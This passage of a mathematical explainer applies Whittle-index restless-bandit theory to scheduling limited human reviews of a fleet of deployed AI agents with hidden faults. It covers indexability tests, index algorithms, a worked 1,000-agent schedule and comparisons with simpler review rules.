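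With the right price, the best schedule for the relaxed problem reviews every agent whose index is above the price and leaves alone every agent whose index is below it. At the price itself it may do either, which allows it to meet the average budget. Whittle's rule for the real problem uses the same indices without a fixed cut-off: **in each period, review the $M$ agents with the highest current indices.**

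The rule doesn't require knowing the price. Each agent's index depends only on that agent's own model, so it doesn't change when agents are added or the number of reviewers changes. The price is still needed for the bound and for decisions about capacity.

An index can be negative if a review does more harm than good, perhaps because it interrupts urgent work. *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits* (Verloop, 2016) allows at most $M$ active projects instead of exactly $M$, and activates only those with positive indices. The fictitious agents from the first section have the same effect, because their index is zero and they take up slots before any agent with a negative index can. If each review has a direct cost, such as a fee to an outside reviewer, one subtracts it from the index.

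Niño-Mora and Pellitero García also describe an alternative that keeps the price fixed and ranks agents by how much a review today would save, net of the price. This rule works even when the Whittle index doesn't exist. One version leaves slots empty when no remaining agent has a positive net saving, and another always fills all $M$. Filling them makes more sense when reviewers are on salary, because an unused slot can't be saved for tomorrow. Even if a slot is worth $52.30 on average, a review worth $30 is better than none.

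### Where the approximation enters

The relaxed solution is exact for the relaxed problem. The approximation enters when the $M$ highest indices replace all the indices above the price.

For the fleet of 100 agents, ranking by index is the same as ranking by time since the last review, so the rule cycles through the fleet in order, 30 agents a day. After the first round, every agent waits three or four days between reviews. The average loss is $1,141 a day, which equals the lower bound, so no schedule can do better.

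That fleet is easy to schedule because beliefs about its agents change predictably. Demand for reviews is less regular when agents stop visibly at random or when a monitor raises flags. Suppose the relaxed solution for 1,000 agents reviews each agent on 10% of days, independently of the others. It needs 100 reviews a day on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so on 95% of days it needs between about 81 and 119. A day with 130 would be rare, but such days would be much more common soon after launch if many of the agents had started work on the same day.

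When the relaxed solution calls for 130 reviews, the real schedule postpones the 30 with the lowest indices. Their indices exceed the price by the least, so a short delay usually does little harm. When the relaxed solution calls for only 70, the 30 spare slots can go to postponed reviews or to agents below the cut-off.

The index doesn't account for such queues. Its calculation assumes that an agent can be reviewed on any future day at the same price, but an agent that misses out on a busy day may have to wait several more. Suppose 50 agents are due to run risky migrations on Friday. A scheduler that planned ahead would allow for Friday's shortage when choosing Thursday's reviews, whereas the index rule scores each agent without regard to the others. *Dynamic Selection Problems* (2022) studies mostly problems with a fixed end date, where each period can have its own multiplier, so Friday's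 reviews can have a higher price than Thursday's.

Random swings in demand matter less in larger fleets. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, note that the fraction of projects in each state typically fluctuates by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 agents and 1,000 reviews a day, the standard deviation of demand is 30, or 3% of the budget instead of 9.5%. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that as the fleet and the budget grow in proportion, the best real schedule's performance per project approaches that of the relaxed one. This result does not establish whether the index rule performs as well.

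### What one more review is worth

The price also measures the value of extra capacity, because it is the rate at which the relaxation bound falls as the budget grows. In the fleet of 100 agents, a 31st daily review would reduce the average loss by $52.30 a day, from $1,141 to about $1,089, so the extra review is worth buying if it costs less than $52.30.

The price of $52.30 applies only to small changes in the number of reviews, however, because each extra review tends to save less as the fleet gets more of them. Suppose another reviewer would cost $400 a day and could do eight reviews. The first three would save $52.30 each, the fourth $36.10, and the other four $28 each, because by then they would be shortening intervals from three days to two. The total saving would be $305 a day, $95 less than the reviewer's cost. Valuing all eight reviews at $52.30 would give $418.40 and wrongly favor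 hiring. Losing eight reviews from the present budget would add about $506 a day to the loss.

For a change of this size, a manager should compute the bound at both budgets and compare the two. In this example, real schedules achieve both bounds, so the difference between them is the true saving. In other fleets, real losses exceed the bounds by amounts that may vary with the budget, so if the decision is close, the manager should simulate the schedule at both staffing levels.

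Prices can also show whether reviewers are assigned to the right departments. If the price of a review is $80 for one department's fleet and $30 for another's, moving one daily review from the second to the first saves about $50 a day, provided the reviewers can do either job. Further moves save less, and the division is right when the two prices are equal.

Staffing decisions need more accurate loss estimates than scheduling does. Overestimating every agent's losses by a factor of two leaves the daily schedule unchanged, but it doubles the price, so the organisation could hire reviewers who cost more than they save.

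## Checking that an index exists and computing it

Whittle's rule works only if each state has a single switching price. An agent could be worth leaving alone when a review costs $60 but worth reviewing when it costs $70, and it would then have no clear place in the ranking.

### What indexability means

Take one agent, and let the passive set $\mathcal{P}(\lambda)$ contain the states in which leaving it alone is optimal when a review costs $\lambda$. The agent is indexable if this set only grows as the price rises, from no states at all to every state:

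$$\lambda<\lambda'\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal{P}(\lambda)\subseteq\mathcal{P}(\lambda').$$

The index of state $i$ is then the price at which $i$ joins the set, and $i$ never leaves it. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, point out that this usual definition is ambiguous because several policies can be optimal at the same price. They require the inclusion to hold for every choice of optimal policies, which guarantees a unique index. For a long-run average, they also require an optimal policy to prescribe good actions even in states that the agent passes through only briefly, where mistakes don't affect the average.

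Gast and colleagues give a three-state example that isn't indexable, and *Lagrangian Index Policy for Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (2024) uses the same kind of process. The table gives the chance of moving from each state to each of the three states after a period of rest or work.

| From state | Rest, to 1 | Rest, to 2 | Rest, to 3 | Work, to 1 | Work, to 2 | Work, to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
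| 1 | 0.5% | 79.3% | 20.2% | 71.8% | 25.4% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 55.8% | 41.5% | 34.7% | 9.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 24.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 95.6% | 2.9% |

The reward for working is 0.699 in state 1, 0.362 in state 2 and 0.715 in state 3, and the reward for resting is zero. Comparing the long-run average profit of all eight policies shows which is best at each price.

| Price per period of work | States worth working in |
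|---|---|
| below 0.416 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0.416 to 0.509 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.509 to 0.660 | 1 |
| 0.660 to 0.694 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.694 to 0.715 | 3 |
| above 0.715 | none |

In state 3, working is optimal at prices below 0.416, resting is optimal from 0.416 to 0.660, working is optimal again from 0.660 to 0.715, and resting is optimal above that. Resting in state 3 usually leads to state 1, where work earns a high reward and the process tends to stay. Working in state 3 nearly always leads to state 2, where work earns the lowest reward. At a price of 0.6, working in state 1 still yields a profit of about 0.1 per period, which makes it worth resting in state 3 to get there. At 0.7, working in state 1 makes a small loss, and the only profit left is the 0.015 from working in state 3.

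*Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) warns that software written for a unique index may produce errors or fail to converge on such a process. The software may also produce a plausible answer that depends on an arbitrary setting. For state 3, a bisection converges to 0.416 if its starting range is 0 to 1, but to 0.715 if the range is 0 to 1.4. The other two states have proper switching prices of 0.694 and 0.509, so state 3 ranks last at 0.416 and first at 0.715.

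Gast and colleagues generated 100,000 random processes of each of several kinds to see how often indexability fails. When every state could lead to every other, all of the ten-state processes were indexable. When the process could only stay put or move to a neighbouring state, 54% of the ten-state processes were indexable, and 1.8% of those with 50 states. An agent that works through a task stage by stage moves in this second way, so a model of it may not be indexable. Random processes exaggerate the problem, since real models have more structure. The hidden-fault model is always indexable, although it allows even fewer moves from each state.

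Indexability makes the index well defined but doesn't guarantee that the resulting schedule is good. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) gives counterexamples.

### Proving that a model is indexable

When Whittle introduced indexability, he wrote that he would like simple sufficient conditions for it but that "at the moment, none are known". According to Niño-Mora, most later authors have used threshold policies, which review an agent once its state passes some level. They show that a threshold policy is optimal at every price, find the best threshold for each price, and show that it rises with the price. The set of states in which the agent is not reviewed then grows with the price, as indexability requires, and the index of a state is the price at which the best threshold reaches that state. The hard part is usually proving that no other policy does better than a threshold policy,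 and Niño-Mora notes that authors have often simply assumed this.

Niño-Mora's own method, which uses what he calls partial conservation laws, avoids that step. It tracks two totals under a threshold policy, the reward and the number of reviews. Suppose one agent gets a review today and another in the same state doesn't, and both follow the same threshold policy from tomorrow. The method requires:

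- that the agent reviewed today always uses more reviews in total;
- that the extra reward per extra review, with the threshold set at the agent's present state, never falls as the state gets worse;
- that when the threshold moves past a state, the reward lost equals the reviews saved multiplied by that state's ratio of reward to reviews.

If these conditions hold, threshold policies are optimal, the model is indexable, and the ratio is the Whittle index. Niño-Mora and Pellitero García verify them for the treatment model, both with discounting and for the long-run average.

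Some indexable models fail these conditions. *Conditions for Indexability of Restless Bandits* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2020) revisits a three-state example of Niño-Mora's that is indexable even though working in more states leads to less work overall. Starting from state 1, a policy that works only in state 2 uses 6.65 discounted periods of work, while one that works in states 1 and 2 uses 5.66.

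The easiest proof applies to restart models, in which the agent's condition after a review doesn't depend on its condition before. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan prove that every such model is indexable, whatever the losses and however the agent changes between reviews. In the hidden-fault model with discounting, let $\Omega$ be the price of a review plus the discounted cost of everything after it. Because a review resets the agent, $\Omega$ is the same in every state. Waiting $\tau$ periods before the review costs an expected loss $L$ in the meantime but postpones $\Omega$, so waiting is better when

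$$L+\beta^{\tau}\,\Omega<\Omega,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{L}{1-\beta^{\tau}}<\Omega.$$

In the second inequality, the agent's state affects only the left side and the price affects only the right side, which rises with the price. So if waiting is better than reviewing at one price, it is also better at every higher price.

Akbarzadeh and Mahajan extend the argument to any finite number of hidden conditions in their study of machines that nobody can observe between visits. An organisation that redeploys agents from a clean configuration can therefore rely on the theorem even if some new deployments are defective. It can't rely on the theorem if repairs sometimes fail, because an agent that was faulty before the review is then more likely to be faulty afterwards than one that was not.

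### The index for the hidden-fault model

For the hidden-fault model with no self-recovery ($q=0$), a short calculation gives the index for long-run average loss. With $s=1-p$, the belief $k$ days after a review is $1-s^k$. As before, the only decision is how many days to leave between reviews.

With a review every $k$ days, the agent causes an expected loss on $k-1$ days and none on the day of the review. Its average daily cost, including the price of reviews, is

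$$C_k=\frac{\lambda+c\,S_k}{k},\qquad S_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-s^j)=k-\frac{1-s^k}{p}.$$

Lengthening the interval to $k+1$ days adds one more day of loss, $c(1-s^k)$. The two intervals cost the same when

$$\frac{\lambda+c\,S_k}{k}=\frac{\lambda+c\,S_k+c(1-s^k)}{k+1}.$$

Solving for $\lambda$ gives the index:

$$W(k)=c\left[k(1-s^k)-S_k\right]=c\left[\frac{1-s^k}{p}-k\,s^k\right].$$

The first form is easy to compute by hand, as $k$ times today's expected loss minus the total expected loss on the earlier days since the last review. In the earlier example, with $p=0.10$ and $c=\$100$, the expected losses on the first three days are \$10, \$19 and \$27.10, so the index on day three is $3\times27.10-(10+19)$, or \$52.30, as before.

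The index rises every day, because

$$W(k+1)-W(k)=c\,(k+1)\,p\,s^k>0.$$

Because $W(k)$ rises with $k$, the problem is indexable. Lengthening the interval from $k$ to $k+1$ days saves money exactly when $\lambda$ is above $W(k)$, so lengthening it saves money only up to some point. Raising $\lambda$ moves that point later, which adds states to the passive set and removes none. An agent already past the best interval should get a review at once, because another day of waiting would cost more than an average day under the best schedule.

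One day after a review, the index is $W(1)=cp$, which is today's expected loss. As $k$ grows, the index approaches $c/p$. By then the agent is almost certainly faulty and would stay faulty without a review. A repair gives it $1/p$ sound days on average before the next fault, counting the day of the review, and each of those days saves $c$. For the agents in the example, the limit is $1,000, the top of the price range.

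If agents can recover on their own, the same calculation applies, using the slower-rising beliefs from the earlier formula. The result agrees with the index that Niño-Mora and Pellitero García derive for the long-run average. The limit falls to $cp/(p+q)^2$. A self-recovery rate of only 5% a day reduces it from $1,000 to $444, partly because the fault might have gone away anyway.

Their formula also covers beliefs that fall between two days' values, which is useful for a new agent whose initial belief comes from pre-launch tests. It interpolates linearly between the indices for those two days. In the example, a belief of 30% falls between day three (belief 27.1%, index $52.30) and day four (belief 34.4%, index $81.46), so its index is $63.90.

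### How the index differs from today's risk

The highest-risk-first rule scores an agent by its expected loss today, $c(1-s^k)$. In a fleet of identical agents, this score and the index give the same ranking, since both rise with the time since the last review. The rankings can differ when the agents are not identical. The table compares agents with $c=\$100$ and two different fault probabilities.

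| Days since review | Risk score, $p=0.02$ | Index, $p=0.02$ | Risk score, $p=0.10$ | Index, $p=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 4 | $7.76 | $19.21 | $34.39 | $81.46 |
| 10 | $18.29 | $97.56 | $65.13 | $302.64 |
| 20 | $33.24 | $326.74 | $87.84 | $635.27 |
| Limit | $100 | $5,000 | $100 | $1,000 |

A reliable agent 20 days after its last review and an unreliable one after four days both have about a one-in-three chance of being faulty. The highest-risk-first rule ranks the unreliable agent first by a narrow margin. But the reliable agent's index is four times as high, because a repair to it lasts 50 days on average, compared with ten for the unreliable agent. Niño-Mora and Pellitero García prove more generally that, in their discounted model, a higher fault probability never raises the index at a given belief.

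An agent with $p=0.5$ has an index below $200 no matter how long it has gone without a review. The organisation would probably do better to redesign or replace such an agent than to keep repairing it.

### Computing the index numerically

Models with several stages, failed repairs or visible stoppages often have no closed formula for the index. The simplest numerical method is the bisection used earlier for the relaxation price, repeated for each state. At each trial price, one checks whether the best policy reviews the agent in that state. Finding 60 indices between zero and $1,000 to the nearest cent takes 17 steps per state, or 1,020 one-agent problems in total. That is manageable for a small model, but the work grows quickly with the number of states, and bisection can't detect that a model isn't indexable.

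*Indexability of Finite State Restless Multi-Armed Bandit and Rollout Policy* (2023) checks examples by comparing the best policies at a series of prices. This is a useful first check, but it can miss a reversal if the prices are too far apart. In the three-state process above, checking only prices of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would suggest that state 3 joins the passive set and stays there.

A faster approach finds all the indices in one pass, from lowest to highest. It starts at a price so low that a review is worthwhile in every state, then raises the price until, in some state, leaving the agent alone is as good as reviewing it. That price is the state's index. The algorithm then adds the state to the passive set and continues raising the price. Niño-Mora developed this adaptive-greedy algorithm for models that satisfy his conservation laws, and Akbarzadeh and Mahajan extended it to every indexable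 model with finitely many states. In their version, $D(x)$ is the expected discounted loss and $N(x)$ is the expected discounted number of reviews for an agent that starts in state $x$.

```
P = empty set                      # states in which to leave the agent alone
while some state is outside P:
    find D and N for the policy "review outside P"
    for each state y outside P:
        find D_y and N_y for the policy "review outside P and y"
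        price(y) = smallest value, over states x with N(x) ≠ N_y(x), of
                   (D_y(x) - D(x)) / (N(x) - N_y(x))
    lowest = smallest price(y)
    for each y with price(y) = lowest:
        index(y) = lowest
        add y to P
```

The ratio is the extra loss per review saved. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan run the algorithm on the three-state example that does not satisfy the conservation laws. In the first round, the candidate values for states 1, 2 and 3 are 0.18, 0.95 and 0.64, so state 1 gets the lowest, 0.18, as its index. In the second round, the candidates for states 2 and 3 change to 0.91 and 0.57, so state 3 gets 0.57. State 2 gets 0.80 in the last round. The candidates change because the value of work in one state depends on what the policy does in the others.

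Consecutive policies differ in only one state, so only one row of the transition matrix changes. The Sherman–Morrison formula can therefore update the previous solution, which is faster than solving each policy from scratch. The total work for $n$ states is then on the order of $n^3$. *A fast-pivoting algorithm for Whittle's restless bandit index* reduces it to about $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$ arithmetic operations after an initial set-up.

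Akbarzadeh and Mahajan's algorithm needs a model already known to be indexable. The algorithm of Gast and colleagues tests for indexability as it runs, which raises the number of operations to about $n^3$. Before accepting each new price, it checks whether any state in the passive set has become worth reviewing again. In the non-indexable process above, it moves state 3 to the passive set at a price of 0.416 and state 2 at 0.509. At the next candidate price, 0.699, state 3 is worth reviewing again, so the algorithm stops and reports that the process isn't indexable. On a 2020 laptop, testing indexability and computing the indices together took 0.2 seconds for 1,000 states and a little over eight minutes for 15,000.

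With long-run average loss, the algorithm sometimes cannot determine whether an index exists. This can happen if the agent's long-run state depends on its starting state. Suppose that reviewers can permanently withdraw an agent and that faults never disappear by themselves. If reviewers never review the agent, it stays withdrawn if it starts withdrawn and ends up permanently faulty if it starts out working, so there is no single average loss. Discounting later losses slightly avoids this problem.

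### What to use when there is no index

If a model fails the test, a good substitute is the fixed-price ranking from the previous section, known as the Lagrangian index. With the price set at $\lambda^*$, the value that gives the best relaxation bound, the net saving from a review today is

$$d_n(i)=\left[c_n^0(i)+\sum_j p_n^0(i,j)\,h_n(j)\right]-\left[c_n^1(i)+\lambda^*+\sum_j p_n^1(i,j)\,h_n(j)\right].$$

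Here $h_n(j)$ is the relative future cost of being in state $j$, found by solving the one-agent problem at $\lambda^*$. The first bracket is the cost of leaving the agent alone today and the second is the cost of reviewing it, both assuming the best decisions afterwards. The scheduler reviews the $M$ agents with the largest $d_n$.

This number always exists, because it involves only one Lagrange multiplier. For a large collection of the non-indexable three-state processes, with capacity to work on 40% of them at a time, the best multiplier is 0.660, and the gain from work is 0.087 in state 1, zero in state 3 and −0.268 in state 2. The ranking is therefore 1, 3, 2, which matches neither of the rankings from bisection. In simulations of this process, *Lagrangian Index Policy for Restless Bandits with Average Reward* found that Lagrangian indices earned much more than estimated Whittle indices.

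The linear programme for the relaxation bound provides the same information. Solving it gives $\lambda^*$ and the multipliers on the flow-balance constraints, which are the relative costs $h_n$, up to the solver's sign convention. Niño-Mora describes a rule of this type that he and Bertsimas built from the programme's optimal solution. Their rule also does not require indexability.

When the Whittle index exists, Niño-Mora and Pellitero García show for their model that $d_n$ is positive exactly when the Whittle index is above $\lambda^*$. Both rules then count the same reviews as worthwhile at $\lambda^*$, though they may rank them differently. The Lagrangian index has to be recalculated more often, because $\lambda^*$ depends on the whole fleet and the review budget. If the organisation adds 200 agents or loses a reviewer, it has to recalculate every agent's Lagrangian index, but not the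 existing Whittle indices.

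## A worked schedule for 1,000 agents and 100 reviews a day

The hidden-fault model always has an index, so building a schedule takes little more than arithmetic. This example uses an invented fleet of 800 routine agents and 200 high-stakes agents, with invented fault rates and losses. Reviewers can examine 100 agents a day. A sound routine agent has a 10% chance of developing a fault each day ($p=0.10$), and a faulty one causes 1 unit of loss a day ($c=1$). High-stakes agents are more reliable ($p=0.02$), but a faulty one causes 10 units of loss a day ($c=10$). Faults never disappear by themselves.

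### Indices and beliefs

With these numbers, the formula from the previous section gives a routine agent an index of $10-(10+k)\,0.9^k$ and a high-stakes agent an index of $500-10\,(50+k)\,0.98^k$, where $k$ is the number of days since the agent's last review.

| Days since review | Belief, routine | Index, routine | Belief, high-stakes | Index, high-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.10 | 2.0% | 0.20 |
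| 3 | 27.1% | 0.52 | 5.9% | 1.17 |
| 5 | 41.0% | 1.14 | 9.6% | 2.84 |
| 6 | 46.9% | 1.50 | 11.4% | 3.93 |
| 7 | 52.2% | 1.87 | 13.2% | 5.17 |
| 11 | 68.6% | 3.41 | 19.9% | 11.55 |
| 12 | 71.8% | 3.79 | 21.5% | 13.48 |
| 13 | 74.6% | 4.15 | 23.1% | 15.52 |

A high-stakes agent last reviewed six days ago ranks just above a routine agent last reviewed 12 days ago, although the routine agent is about six times as likely to be faulty.

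### Finding the price

For a given penalty per review, the best time to review an agent is the first day its index exceeds the penalty. Trying a few penalties shows how many reviews the fleet would use at each one.

| Price | Routine agents | High-stakes agents | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | every 8 days | every 5 days | 140.0 |
| 3.0 | every 10 days | every 6 days | 113.3 |
| 3.6 | every 12 days | every 6 days | 100.0 |
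| 4.0 | every 13 days | every 7 days | 90.1 |
| 5.0 | every 16 days | every 7 days | 78.6 |

At 3.6, the routine agents need $800/12$ reviews a day and the high-stakes agents need $200/6$, which add up to exactly 100. Any value between about 3.41 and 3.79, the routine index on days 11 and 12, gives the same result. A 101st daily review would save 3.41 units, because reviewers could see some routine agents after 11 days, while the 100th saves 3.79.

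### Meeting the limit every day

The budget is 100 reviews every day, not just on average. The schedule can meet this budget by dividing the fleet into 100 groups, each with eight routine agents and two high-stakes ones, and giving each group one review a day. In a 12-day cycle, the first high-stakes agent gets days 1 and 7, the second gets days 4 and 10, and the routine agents get one each of the other eight days. This gives every agent the review interval that the relaxed problem calls for.

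Over 12 days, a routine agent causes an expected loss of 4.82 units, or 0.402 a day. A high-stakes agent causes 2.92 units over six days, or 0.487 a day. The fleet's total is therefore

$$800\times0.402+200\times0.487\approx 322+97=419\text{ units a day.}$$

This is also the relaxation bound, since the relaxed solution uses the same intervals. The optimality gap is zero, so no other schedule with 100 reviews a day can have a lower average loss.

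The index rule maintains this schedule without reference to groups or cycles. Each day, the 100 agents that are due have indices of 3.79 or 3.93, and no other agent's index is above 3.41. The rule also reaches the schedule from a bad start. If all 1,000 agents are reviewed on the day before launch, the first three days' reviews all go to high-stakes agents, and the last 100 routine agents wait until day 15. From day 20, every interval is 12 or 6 days.

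The gap is zero for the same reason as in the earlier fleet of 100 agents. No signals arrive between reviews, so beliefs follow a fixed path, as Niño-Mora and Pellitero García note. The scheduler can therefore spread out the demand for reviews in advance.

Even predictable review cycles don't always fit together. Fitting them together is the pinwheel scheduling problem, in which each task must recur within a set number of days and there is room for one task a day. Suppose a reviewer who does one review a day must see one agent at least every two days, another every three days and a third every six days. The load is $1/2+1/3+1/6=1$ review a day, which equals the reviewer's capacity, but no schedule works. Whenever the reviewer sees the third agent, the first needs a review the day before and the day after, so the second goes three days without a review and is late. Fujiwara, Gutowski and colleagues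 (2026), in *A Simple Computer-Assisted Proof of the 5/6-Bound*, prove that any set of cycles fits if the load is at most 5/6. They also cite an older result that cycles of two different whole-number lengths fit at any load up to 1, as the 12-day and six-day cycles in this section's schedule do.

A larger fleet makes such clashes easier to avoid. Suppose there are six copies of the impossible trio and six reviewers, each doing one review a day. Three reviewers can each alternate between two of the two-day agents, two can each rotate through three of the three-day agents, and the sixth can rotate through the remaining six agents.

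### Comparison with simpler rules

| Rule | Routine agents | High-stakes agents | Routine loss | High-stakes loss | Total loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | every 12 days | every 6 days | 322 | 97 | 419 |
| Highest-risk-first | every 15 days | every 4 or 5 days | 376 | 66 | 442 |
| Everyone equally often | every 10 days | every 10 days | 279 | 171 | 450 |
| In proportion to fault probability | every 8 or 9 days | every 42 days | 241 | 638 | 879 |
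| No reviews, in the long run | never | never | 800 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

Most of the benefit comes from doing reviews at all. Reviewing every agent equally often requires no modelling and removes 84% of the loss that the fleet would have without reviews, while the index schedule removes 85%. The remaining loss is 7.3% higher under equal rotation than under the index schedule, and 5.5% higher under highest-risk-first.

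Highest-risk-first spends too many reviews on the high-stakes agents. A high-stakes agent four days after its last review and a routine agent after 14 days have almost the same expected loss today, 0.776 and 0.771 units, so the rule ranks the high-stakes agent first. But after a review, the high-stakes agent's expected loss returns to that level in four days, while the routine agent's takes 14. The routine agent therefore has the higher Whittle index, 4.51 compared with 1.92.

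A gap of 5.5% is within the range Akbarzadeh and Mahajan found in *Partially observable restless bandits with restarts*, which simulated machines that nobody can observe between services. Costs there were up to 14.6% lower under Whittle's rule than under the myopic rule. The difference was usually larger with one service person for all the machines than with five.

Reviewing agents in proportion to how often they fail is by far the worst of the four review rules, partly because it ignores the stakes. But it does badly even when every item matters equally. *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* examines how often a search engine should revisit web pages to keep its copies up to date. A copy goes stale when the page changes and stays stale until the next visit, much as an agent stays faulty until its next review. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved in that paper that visiting all pages equally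 often always keeps more copies fresh than visiting them in proportion to how often they change.

Managers may find two features of the index schedule uncomfortable. On an average day, about 322 routine agents and 10 high-stakes ones are working with a fault. Reviewers find faults in about 48 of the 67 routine agents they examine but only four of the 33 high-stakes ones. A manager who judged reviews by the number of faults found would move reviewers to the routine agents, which would increase the total loss.

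### Losing ten reviews a day

If the budget falls to 90 reviews a day, the price rises to about 4.15. High-stakes agents then wait seven days between reviews, while 780 of the routine agents wait 13 days and the other 20 wait 14. The cycles can be staggered so that exactly 90 agents are due each day: 60 routine agents on the 13-day cycle, 28 or 29 high-stakes agents, and one or two routine agents on the 14-day cycle.

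The loss rises from 419 to about 458 units a day, or 3.86 units for each lost review. This is slightly more than the 3.79 expected from the old price range.

### The agent that never gets a review

If we add one more routine agent to the original fleet, with $p=0.30$ and $c=1$, reviewers never examine it under the index rule, even though it goes wrong three times as often as the other routine agents. Its index can never exceed $c/p$, which is 3.33, and an agent needs an index of at least 3.41 to be reviewed. The agent stays in service, and after ten days it is 97% likely to be faulty.

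Reviewing the unreliable agent saves at most 3.33 units because its repairs last so briefly, while reviewing an ordinary routine agent that is due saves 3.79. A highest-risk-first schedule would review the unreliable agent every five days, three times as often as the other routine agents, and the repairs would rarely last until the next review.

Cho and Garcia-Molina found the same effect with web pages. In one example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the search engine can make five visits a day. The best rates are 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 visits a day, respectively. The page that changes most often gets no visits because a fresh copy would go stale almost at once. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) notes that the importance of each page also substantially affects the best policy. Importance matters for agents too. If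 the unreliable agent had $c=10$, its index would reach 7.2 two days after a review, and reviewers would examine it every other day. The index rule abandons only agents whose faults are frequent and do little harm.

Research on health programmes has found neglect on a much larger scale. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated 100 patients with ten interventions per round, and almost half the patients never received one under Whittle's rule. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, explain that the index favours the patients whom an intervention most helps to stay in a good state, even if the same few are chosen repeatedly. Li and Varakantham describe a vicious circle in which neglected patients end up in a condition that an intervention can barely improve. The unreliable agent is different because a review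 would repair it however long it had waited, but the repair wouldn't last.

The case for never reviewing this agent is also fragile, because it assumes that an old fault does no more damage per day than a new one. Suppose each of its faults does 1 unit of damage on the first day and 0.01 more each day than the day before. The agent's index then grows without limit. It reaches 3.80 on day 12, just above the index of an ordinary routine agent, so reviewers would examine it every 12 days. Cho and Garcia-Molina found a similar reversal when they minimised how long copies of pages had been out of date instead of the number of outdated copies. The fastest-changing page then received the most visits, though only slightly more than the others.

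The organisation also gains little by following the calculated schedule strictly. If it reviewed the unreliable agent every 12 days anyway, and let a few routine agents wait an extra day, the fleet's loss would rise by only about 0.04 units a day. It might well accept that increase to guarantee a minimum review frequency.

It would be better to fix the cause of the agent's faults or withdraw the agent. If engineers could reduce its fault rate to 10%, the loss would fall by about 0.3 units a day, even after charging for the reviews it would then receive. If they can't, and the organisation has no reviews to spare for it, the agent will be faulty nearly all the time and cause a loss of 1 unit a day. Withdrawing it is then better unless its work, done properly, would be worth more than that.

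NIST's *Manage*, part of the US standards agency's playbook for AI risk, already asks organisations to decide whether an AI system's deployment should proceed. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by a US privacy group, lists metrics for decisions to "supersede, bypass or deactivate" AI systems among the recommended actions. Comparing $c/p$ with the review price would be one such metric. In the original fleet, it flags routine agents with a fault rate above about 29%. With 90 reviews a day, the threshold drops to 24%, so organisations that cut reviewers should also reconsider which agents to keep.

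### When all the routine agents get worse

Suppose instead that the fault rate of all 800 routine agents doubles to 20% a day. The best schedule doesn't change. The routine index is now 3.63 on day 11 and 3.83 on day 12, so at any threshold between those values reviewers still examine routine agents every 12 days and high-stakes agents every six, using exactly 100 reviews a day. Faults appear sooner, which makes a review more urgent, but repairs last half as long, which at this interval reduces the value of a review by nearly the same amount.

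The loss rises from 419 to about 587 units a day. Highest-risk-first would move about seven reviews a day from high-stakes agents to routine ones, and its loss would be about 594.

Even if every routine agent had a fault rate of 30%, like the agent that never got a review, the 12-day and six-day cycles would still be best. The price would fall to between 3.05 and 3.12 because reviewers would have no better routine agents to review, and an index that can approach 3.33 would then be high enough to justify a review. The same cycles are best at every rate between 10% and 30%, so an organisation that knew only that the routine fault rate was in that range could still set the best schedule. Its losses would be much harder to predict, because they could be anywhere from 419 to 678 units a day.

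## How far the index schedule can fall short of the best one

The schedule for 1,000 agents was optimal because its review cycles fitted together. The index rule doesn't always produce an optimal schedule, and how far it falls short depends largely on how many agents are in the fleet and how long they will run.

### Small fleets

When only a few agents compete for one person's time, the best order can depend on which other agents are waiting. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proved this for agents that all ask the same person questions. Each agent in their model lacks a piece of information. It can search old records, though the search may fail, or ask the person, who answers at most one question per period. Each period a task remains unfinished adds a penalty, and searches, questions and answers add small penalties of their own.

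The counterexample has three tasks. The person is always available, a search costs 0.01, and a question and its answer together cost 0.1. One search shows whether the records contain the information.

| Task | Cost of each unfinished period | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose only A and B are waiting. The person can answer A while B searches, or answer B while A searches. The first period costs 5.11 either way (5 for the two unfinished tasks, 0.1 for the answer and 0.01 for the search). If the person answers A first, B's search fails with probability 90%, and B then costs another 1.1. The expected total is $5.11+0.9\times1.1=6.100$. If the person answers B first, A's search fails with probability 25%, and A then costs another 4.1. The expected total is $5.11+0.25\times4.1=6.135$. Answering A first is therefore better by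 0.035.

Adding C makes it better to answer B before A. C always needs the person, and if it waits behind A or B it adds at least 1.1 to the total cost, for two unfinished periods and an answer. If the other task's search fails, C waits a third period, which adds 0.5. The probability of this is 90% if A is answered first and 25% if B is. C therefore adds 1.55 to the total for answering A first, bringing it to 7.650, and 1.225 to the total for answering B first, bringing it to 7.360.

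A and B are in the same states in both cases, so no score that depends only on a task's own state, such as the Whittle index, can produce both orders. But the unavoidable loss in this example is small. A score that always put B ahead of A would be right with three tasks and only 0.6% worse than the best schedule with two. The proof doesn't rule out the Lagrangian index, because its Lagrange multiplier depends on the whole fleet.

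Wang and colleagues propose a policy that prices the conflict between each pair of tasks. Let $V_i$ be the lowest cost of task $i$ with the person to itself, and $V_{ij}$ the lowest cost of tasks $i$ and $j$ when they share the person. The cost of sharing is

$$\Delta_{ij}=V_{ij}-V_i-V_j.$$

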